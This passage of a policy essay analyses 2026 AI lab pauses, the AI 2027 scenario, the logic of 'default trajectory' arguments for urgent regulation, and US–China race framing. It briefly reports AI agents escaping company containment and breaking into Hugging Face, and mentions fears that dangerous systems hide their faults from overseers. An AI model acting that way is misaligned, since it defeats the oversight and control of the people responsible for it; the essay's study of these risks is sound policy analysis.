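It would look that way even if the pauses had done exactly what one would expect. Suppose that a pause stops all progress and that nobody makes up the lost time. At 15 points a year, a pause of two weeks costs

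15 × 14/365 ≈ 0.6 points.

Counting OpenAI's September pause as eleven days, its maximum length, brings the total to about one point. Anthropic's six weeks would mean a loss of 1.7 points. The true losses are probably smaller, because OpenAI continued some of its training and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research.

Differences of this size are too small to detect with the index. Epoch re-estimates old scores when it updates its data, and its score for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, is 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. That difference equals about ten days of progress at the usual rate, though the model had not changed. The uncertainty around a single score is larger. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is more than five months of progress.

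A slowdown much larger than the pauses of 2026 could go undetected. If the scores for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra could each be off by two points in either direction, the gain between them might be anything from 13 to 21 points, or from 12 to 19 points a year. A fall in the true rate from 15 to 12 points a year, equivalent to losing more than ten weeks of progress in a year, would fit within that range. Averaging over more models narrows the range but mixes months with pauses and months without them.

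The index also lags behind development, because it records a model only once someone can test it, often months after the developer made the choices that determined its ability. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so its score can't reflect the pause later that month. The first model from Anthropic's postponed run won't have a score until some time in 2027. A shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra may never get one, which would make progress look slower than it was inside the company.

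Even a perfect index would show only the pace that occurred, not the pace that would have occurred without restraint. Suppose that AI tools for researchers had raised the underlying rate from 15 to 18 points a year, and that pauses and new security work had slowed it by three points. The index would still show 15, and readers would conclude that nothing had changed. The underlying rate may in fact have risen. In his September essay Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past. If METR is right, Anthropic sped up in the same year that it paused training environments and put off a major run. Restraint would then have offset only a small part of a large acceleration, and a steady public index would show neither effect.

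### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project calculated that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

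Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Amodei is describing Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, who gain up to six weeks on it. Lifland is describing when anyone reaches a given level of AI. By that measure, a company that delays one training run but continues its research loses much less time, because the delayed model benefits from the better methods its researchers keep finding. In notes to his essay, Amodei accepts that continuing smaller-scale research will offset part of the delay but not all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

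Lifland expects a larger delay from the 14-day waiting period, though it sounds like a much smaller sacrifice. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The rule applies to every new frontier model, so Anthropic would wait two weeks before using each one to help build the next, and the delays would accumulate in the process that is supposed to make progress explosive.

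Amodei also wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the estimates have wide uncertainty, and they come from the AI Futures Project's model, whose forecasts missed the speed-up that its makers accepted in November. They are more useful for comparing kinds of restraint than for predicting dates.

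The group's November forecast holds "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By Lifland's estimate, a six-week delay at one of the two leading companies was far too small to violate that condition.

The calculation leaves out some effects on other developers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and borrow methods that have already worked. When American companies slow down, their followers have less to copy and probably slow down as well, at least for a while. This is only an estimate, but it counts against assuming that rivals abroad carry on at the same speed.

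### How AI 2027 compares with 2026

Lifland and colleagues graded their AI 2027 scenario in August 2026, 16 months after publication. They found that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI able to replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo thought that 60 percent would mean early 2028.

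Counting from publication, a pace of 70 to 90 percent puts the world two to five months behind the story. Company restraint can't explain much of that gap. It had been building since 2025, and by mid-August the known interruptions to training had lasted weeks at most and had covered only part of the work. One reason Lifland and colleagues give for the gap is that they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research when the story begins, so the real world started further behind than the story assumed. The grading predates OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's postponed run, and the AI Futures Project had listed no newer grading by 24 November.

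They called public salience, the attention people pay to AI as an issue, their biggest error. The survey they used to track it showed no rise, but they thought AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. In the story, public anger puts pressure on the committee that votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, though the same anger comes before both endings. In 2026 the most effective opposition came from inside the companies. If the public takes notice more slowly than the story supposes, pressure on any such committee may also come later, or have to come from others.

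AI 2027 also has China bring its AI projects together in mid-2026 and give priority to acquiring computing power. Lifland and colleagues wrote that this did not seem to have happened, since they would probably have heard about it. They thought the story was roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind, although Epoch's index suggested a gap closer to four. In the story, fear of a mobilised China is the main reason Washington refuses to slow down. Trump refused in September 2026 without that mobilisation, which suggests that a refusal required less pressure than the story assumed.

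By this point in AI 2027, OpenBrain can protect itself against organised criminals and disgruntled employees. The graders thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic deserved that security rating, and the real companies had just shown that they couldn't reliably contain their own AI agents. The story has no public containment failure before 2027. Capabilities therefore advanced more slowly than in AI 2027, but accidents happened sooner and led companies to pause a year before OpenBrain's managers have to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

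## How a default trajectory supports the case for urgent action

The pauses of 2026 create a problem for advocates of a law to slow AI. If companies sometimes hold back without a law, the law deserves credit only for the restraint it adds. But campaigners who account for voluntary restraint in their warnings give people less reason to pass the law. Many arguments for acting quickly on AI handle this problem with a short phrase, such as "by default" or "on the current trajectory", which affects every step of the argument.

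### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. On the default path, there is a substantial chance of a grave outcome by a certain date.
2. An available action would lower that chance by enough to justify its cost.
3. The action takes time, so people have to start well before that date.
4. They should therefore start now.

Barnett and Scher make each of these claims in some form. They warn of extinction on the default trajectory, favour a worldwide halt, expect that in the 2020s or 2030s AI will become smarter than the smartest people, and call for "urgent action" from American national security officials and AI policy researchers.

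The probability of a grave outcome is always conditional on a particular path. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a default path" would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They define this path as one where people keep scaling up AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down".

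The benefit of an action depends as much on the baseline as on the action itself. A treaty that makes AI safe does far more good if AI would otherwise have been catastrophic than if it would have been fairly safe anyway.

The deadline for action also depends on the baseline. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in 2030 on the default path, and a treaty takes three years to negotiate and enforce. Governments then have to start by 2027. If lawsuits, accidents and company pauses would delay dangerous AI until 2033 anyway, governments can wait until 2030. The three-year difference comes only from assumptions about how people react, because the view of the technology is the same in both cases.

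The median date is a poor deadline because the event has an even chance of happening earlier. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028. In the interview's scenario, a president decides on Plan A in 2028 or 2029. By Kokotajlo's estimate, a president who waited until the end of 2028 would have about an even chance of being too late to prevent the automation that Plan A is meant to slow down. He also thinks that learning to make superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year.

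The case for starting now also requires that waiting would do more harm than the extra knowledge is worth. But acting early delays the benefits of AI, and a slowdown that collapses could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all. Kokotajlo points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so if a deal broke down, companies could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much. His team therefore wants the countries involved to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it fails.

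### What a policy adds if restraint may come anyway

In an invented example, the chance of a catastrophe from AI is 40 percent without restraint and 15 percent with a certain policy. Measured from the no-restraint baseline, the policy removes 25 percentage points of risk.

Now suppose there is an even chance that equivalent restraint would come without the policy, perhaps because companies agree on it among themselves. The chance of catastrophe without the policy is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15, or 27.5 percent, and the policy removes only 12.5 points. In general,

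*E* = (1 − *q*) × (*p*₀ − *p*₁)

where *E* is the policy's effect, *q* is the chance that equivalent restraint comes anyway, *p*₀ is the risk without restraint and *p*₁ is the risk with it.

| Chance that equivalent restraint comes anyway | Risk without the policy | Points removed by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 25 |
| 25% | 33.75% | 18.75 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| 75% | 21.25% | 6.25 |
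| 90% | 17.5% | 2.5 |

If the policy's drawbacks mean it must remove at least 15 points to be worthwhile, it passes the test only when the chance of restraint without it is below 40 percent. Two people can agree on the danger, the policy and its drawbacks, and still disagree about whether to adopt it because one of them expects more restraint from everyone else.

The pauses of 2026 should not much change the chance that a policy cutting the risk by more than half comes anyway, since they fell far short of one. For its own proposal, Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it or something like it happens, which is a better guide. If only such a deal would reduce the risk enough, the chance that it comes anyway reduces the benefit of choosing it by at most a fifth. Allowing for weaker restraint, such as a law in one country, would reduce that benefit further.

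An average chance of restraint can also mislead, because it matters whether the restraint occurs in dangerous futures or mild ones. Suppose that half of all futures are dangerous and the policy lowers the risk in them from 70 to 25 percent, while the other half are mild and the policy lowers the risk from 10 to 5 percent. The average risk is still 40 percent without the policy and 15 percent with it.

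If danger alarms people, restraint might come anyway in 80 percent of the dangerous futures and 20 percent of the mild ones. The policy then removes 9 points in the dangerous futures and 4 in the mild ones, for an average of 6.5. But if the most dangerous systems hide their faults until it is too late, as Kokotajlo fears, the harmless ones might cause most of the alarm. With the two percentages swapped, the policy removes 36 points in the dangerous futures and 1 in the mild ones, for an average of 18.5. The overall chance of restraint is one half in both cases, but the policy is nearly three times as valuable in the second.

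The right figure depends on who is deciding, because a baseline should leave out the decision-makers' own choices. If all governments and companies are choosing together whether to restrain AI, the figure is 25 points. A single legislature should use a smaller one if others would supply the rest of the restraint.

### Why a warning leaves out the response it asks for

People who issue warnings want a response, so they have good reason to describe what happens without one. Suppose an engineer finds that a river has a 40 percent chance of flooding a town if the town does nothing, and a 15 percent chance if it raises the banks. If the council will pay for the work only when the published risk is at least 20 percent, the engineer has good reason to publish the 40 percent figure.

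Suppose a forecaster puts a town's flood risk at 40 percent if the council does nothing and 15 percent if it raises the river banks. If she publishes 40 percent, the council raises the banks and the risk falls to 15. If she anticipates this and publishes 15 percent, the council does nothing and the risk stays at 40. Any single figure she publishes will therefore be wrong. If the council responded more gradually, some figure in between would come true, but to find it she would need to model local politics as well as the river. Her best option is to publish both figures with their conditions.

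The other reason to leave out responses is that people who expect others to act may not act themselves. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Imagine several governments, any one of which could prevent a catastrophe alone, at a cost equal to a fifth of the loss it would suffer if nobody did. Each would rather leave the job to someone else. In the symmetrical equilibrium, each government holds back with a probability *x* at which acting and waiting are equally attractive:

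0.2 = *x*^(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of governments, and the right-hand side is the chance that all the others hold back. With two governments, *x* is 0.2 and the chance that neither acts is 4 percent. With ten, *x* is about 0.84 and the chance that none acts is about 17 percent. Adding eight governments that could each prevent the catastrophe therefore makes it about four times as likely. In reality, probably no government could make AI safe alone, but governments face the same temptation to wait when several have to contribute.

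A warning that assumes no response counters the temptation to wait by describing what happens if everyone does. The AI 2027 team seems to have reasoned this way. Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* reports that Kokotajlo told one critic that his team assumes there are "no adults in the room" and that the public therefore needs to discuss AI's future rather than leave it to a few powerful people.

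This defence applies to the warning but not to later calculations. The engineer's 40 percent is the right figure to give the council, but an insurer setting premiums after the council has approved the work would need a different one.

### Conditions the reader can't see

A scenario can fairly leave out the response if readers can tell that it has done so. Often they can't, and sometimes the omission wasn't a deliberate choice. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo explained that an early draft of AI 2027 had SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, becoming law. When the bill failed, the team changed the story so that there is "basically" no meaningful regulation, which he described as reading the tea leaves. The absence of regulation in AI 2027 is therefore a political forecast based on the mood of early 2025, not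 an omission intended to provoke a response. Readers who mistake it for such an omission will think the team considers regulation more likely than it does.

A reader wrote an alternative to the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the decisive acceleration of AI into the next decade. In a reply to critics, they agreed that this could happen. If each such shock has a 30 percent chance, they wrote, none is likely enough to appear in their own scenario, yet at least one will probably happen. For three independent shocks, the chance of at least one is about 66 percent.

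They gave this as part of the reason their median dates were later than 2027. Someone who took the deadline for action from the story would therefore have set it earlier than those medians implied. That can be prudent, since a deadline should leave a margin, but readers ought to know the margin is there.

A shock that delays advanced AI doesn't necessarily make a grave outcome less likely, and may even make it more likely. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, but it could also destroy any chance of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. A market crash could delay the most dangerous systems, but it could also shrink the budgets of the people who test them.

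### Whether warnings make people give up

Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, criticised AI 2027 soon after it came out. She told Reboot that its smooth narrative and emphasis on its authors' forecasting records make the outcome look inevitable, especially to people who have thought little about AI. She complained that it rarely shows readers where they could change things. When it does, the choice belongs to a committee that votes 6–4, so two people whom readers cannot influence decide the future of humanity. A friend of hers in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

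The case for urgent action depends on the claim that some available action would help. If a reader takes the default path as certain, no action can change it, and the argument for urgency collapses. A writer can avoid this contradiction by saying that the outcome is likely because people are unlikely to act. Some readers will take that as a reason to act and others as a reason to give up. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by Max Harms, calls the race ending the only realistic path presented and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. An official who accepted that judgement could conclude that slowing down is hopeless, or that the slowdown in the story starts too late.

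Huang and her interviewer, Jessica, preferred how climate scientists present their findings together with the action they call for. AI 2027 could have marked each tipping point and said what a legislature or company might have done differently. Kokotajlo replied to Huang that policy recommendations would follow and make more sense once people understood "where we're headed by default". She asked why the team couldn't have waited and published the two together. Plan A came out about 15 months later.

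Giving both of the engineer's figures would answer most of Huang's complaint, because the lower one shows what the council can achieve. With only the higher figure, people would have to guess whether anything helps. But Huang's evidence that AI 2027 discouraged people was one friend's reaction, and the 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 had evidently not given up.

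### What happens when the date passes

A warning that gives a date can be publicly proved wrong. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warns of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" in which nobody listens when human-level AI really arrives. He has long thought that forecasts of its arrival within two or three years were far too early. Some of his evidence is now out of date. In the summer of 2025, he could hardly find a field in which language models acted autonomously, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That doesn't make the forecast dates right, and Kokotajlo himself told jasmi.news to expect "a mess in 2027", when people would criticise his team for whatever it had got wrong.

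How much trust a missed date should cost depends on how the forecaster stated it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a group of forecasters is well informed. A well-informed group that gives a median date will see the event by then half the time. For an uninformed group, the event happens by the stated date only 10 percent of the time. If the date passes without the event, the probability that the group is well informed becomes

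(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

So trust in the group should fall from 50 to 36 percent. But if the group gave no probability, a listener who took the date as certain would reason that a well-informed group could not have missed it. Trust would then fall to zero, so omitting the probability reduces trust far more than missing the date does.

A forecast date may also pass without the predicted event because the warning worked. Unless the forecasters had said the date assumed no halt, people would argue over the miss as they argued over RCP8.5. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 clarification should help it in such a dispute, although it did not state the condition as clearly for its earlier dates.

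An argument for urgent action depends less on forecast dates if it calls for measures that make sense across many of them. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, before anyone decides to use it. They argue that this should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt that AI will escape control, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and military instability.

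The cost may also be modest. Plan A estimates that the first hardware for checking compliance would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that later checks would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If so, an Off Switch could be worthwhile even near the bottom of the earlier table, where the policy removes only 2.5 points. Critics could still object that a government able to stop AI work everywhere would be dangerously powerful, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful permanent outcome as middling even in their favoured scenario.

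### "Rivals will not stop"

People who want faster AI development make an argument of the same form. They say that by default a rival will build superintelligence first, by a certain date, and that removing rules and spending more would make this less likely. Because data centres take years to build, they conclude that the country should start now. This baseline also assumes no restraint, in this case by the rival.

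Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. The Trump administration wants to remove regulatory barriers to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that America should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". The paper argues that this reasoning weakens regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

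The argument that rivals will not stop also appears in AI 2027. OpenBrain's managers hesitate to stop using Agent-4 partly because pausing alone could hand China the lead "and with it, control over the future" (Kokotajlo et al.). After the leak, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that human-level AI is inevitable and that America has to be first. Yet China keeps asking for a treaty, because it has far less computing power and fears losing. The managers are right that China's DeepCent wouldn't stop by itself, but they have no grounds for thinking it wouldn't stop as part of a deal, and the argument doesn't distinguish the two cases.

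An invented example shows how the choice between racing and slowing down depends on the rival's response. If America races, the chance of a grave outcome is 35 percent, whether from losing the race, from war or from losing control of the AI. If America slows down and China keeps racing, the chance is 50 percent. If both slow down, it is 10 percent. Someone who thinks China has a 90 percent chance of racing regardless of what America does will put the risk of slowing down at 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10, or 46 percent, and prefer to race. Someone who thinks American restraint would cut China's chance of racing to 40 percent will put the risk at 26 percent and prefer to slow down. The two choices are equally risky if China has a 62.5 percent chance of racing when America slows down.

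Several writers think China is more responsive than the slogan implies. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) relays an argument that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction, that few outside the West promote its stronger forms, and that the race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American models, which fits his view.

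None of this proves that Beijing would hold back once it believed superintelligence was near. Rendall and colleagues themselves describe the danger as a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side may overestimate the other's, and restraint may not reassure anyone if it can't be verified. This is why Plan A calls for a "verified slowdown", as Axios reported, rather than restraint by the United States alone.

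Campaigners for restraint are also inconsistent, because they often treat Washington as open to persuasion while describing a default in which everyone races. People who want to race treat their own government as free to choose and the rival's behavior as fixed. Either side may be right about a particular government, but it needs evidence about that government's politics.

### Whether race forecasts help cause races

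The worry that talk of an AI race produces one is older than the current scenarios. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethical guidelines for AI, warned that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions and cooperation less likely. Critics later accused AI 2027 of encouraging a race by telling millions of readers a vivid story about an arms race that China might win.

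One way forecasts could have this effect is by attracting money. Huang compared this to venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts investment, which then makes the product win. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. According to the study, these stories become locked in because investments then need returns and promises need to be kept.

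Warnings of imminent human-level AI can also frighten officials. Marcus argues that people who issued them gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this may be part of why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated Anthropic so aggressively when it resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

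Sun raised with Kokotajlo the possibility that AI models trained on many internet stories about AI takeovers might come to behave like the AI in them. Kokotajlo rejected this as a reason not to write the stories. If a company's AI would seize power because of a story in its training data, he said, the company was building it so badly that something else would go wrong. He compared the situation to finding raccoons living in a rocket's machinery, where the crew should remove the raccoons but still not board the rocket.

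He took the charge about companies more seriously and said that it kept him awake at night "a bit". He expected them to use AI 2027 to raise money and to excuse cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or to a less careful competitor. He told jasmi.news that companies would do this anyway and would cite something else if AI 2027 did not exist. He also thought that the benefits of public awareness far outweighed the harm, and said he would feel silly not warning the driver of a bus heading for a cliff for fear that the driver would hit the accelerator.

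A footnote in AI 2027, quoted in a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, mentions people who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". Huang argued that intentions don't settle the matter, and she thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence.

Kokotajlo's claim that companies would race anyway is a claim about a default path, so the formula from the policy example applies to it. If companies would have found another excuse nine times out of ten, the story caused at most a tenth of the harm that its critics attribute to it. Likewise, its benefits are large only if the public would not have learned about the dangers from someone else. Kokotajlo can consistently believe that the harm was small and the benefits large. He says it is an open secret that many employees of AI companies already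 expected something like AI 2027, so they learned little from the story, whereas most of the public had heard nothing of the kind.

The order of events partly supports him. The commission recommended its Manhattan Project in 2024, before AI 2027 existed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, who wrote that President Biden's senior officials, in private, also judged every move by whether it kept China from winning. So AI 2027 can't have started the race talk in Washington. But Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which predicted a national project and argued that America must reach superintelligence first, appeared months before the commission reported. Earlier forecasts may have had the influence that critics attribute to AI 2027, though the order of publication can't prove that.

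Marcus thinks the warnings were wrong about how near human-level AI is, and also that they made AI companies much richer and more powerful. These complaints are in tension, because if the extra money sped up AI progress, the early dates in the warnings became slightly less wrong. His case is strongest if the money mostly bought more of an unreliable technology, which is roughly what he believes.

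### How to test the effect of the framing

The claims about fatalism and self-fulfilling races concern how people react to what they read. Huang and Marcus argue from their own observation. Oldenburg and Papyshev are more systematic, but they studied texts rather than readers. They compared how three manifestos, each chosen to represent a different group, describe the future, society, technology and human control over technology. The three are a problem statement from MIRI, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms.

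Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups treat the path of AI as predetermined, and that this narrows the policies people consider. Some of their own summaries conflict with this conclusion. They report that MIRI wants an international halt, which would make no sense if nothing could change the path, and that DAIR regards AI as something people can reshape or refuse. Even where a text presents AI as inevitable, their method can't show whether readers believe it or whether it changes which policies they support.

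An experiment could test how the wording of a default trajectory affects support for action. Researchers would randomly give people one of three texts with identical evidence about AI. The first would say that AI will escape human control by 2030. The second would say that this will happen if governments don't act, and the third would add what governments could do and how much this would lower the risk. Everyone would then answer the same questions about how worried they are, whether they support limits on training AI systems, and whether they think such limits would work. If Huang is right, the first text should raise worry but lower the belief that limits would work. If the defenders of stark warnings are right, the first two texts should raise support for limits at least as much as the third.

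Such an experiment would have to be large. If about half of people support limits, then detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, with an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people in each group, or about 4,700 for all three texts. A study of a few hundred people could easily miss an effect that would decide a referendum. Researchers would also need a fourth text, saying that China will not stop, to see whether this version of the default increases support for going faster.

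Even a large survey would miss the readers whose reactions matter most to the charge about arms races, because they are a small number of officeholders. One of them, Vice President JD Vance, had read AI 2027 when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause, given the arms race, if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know.
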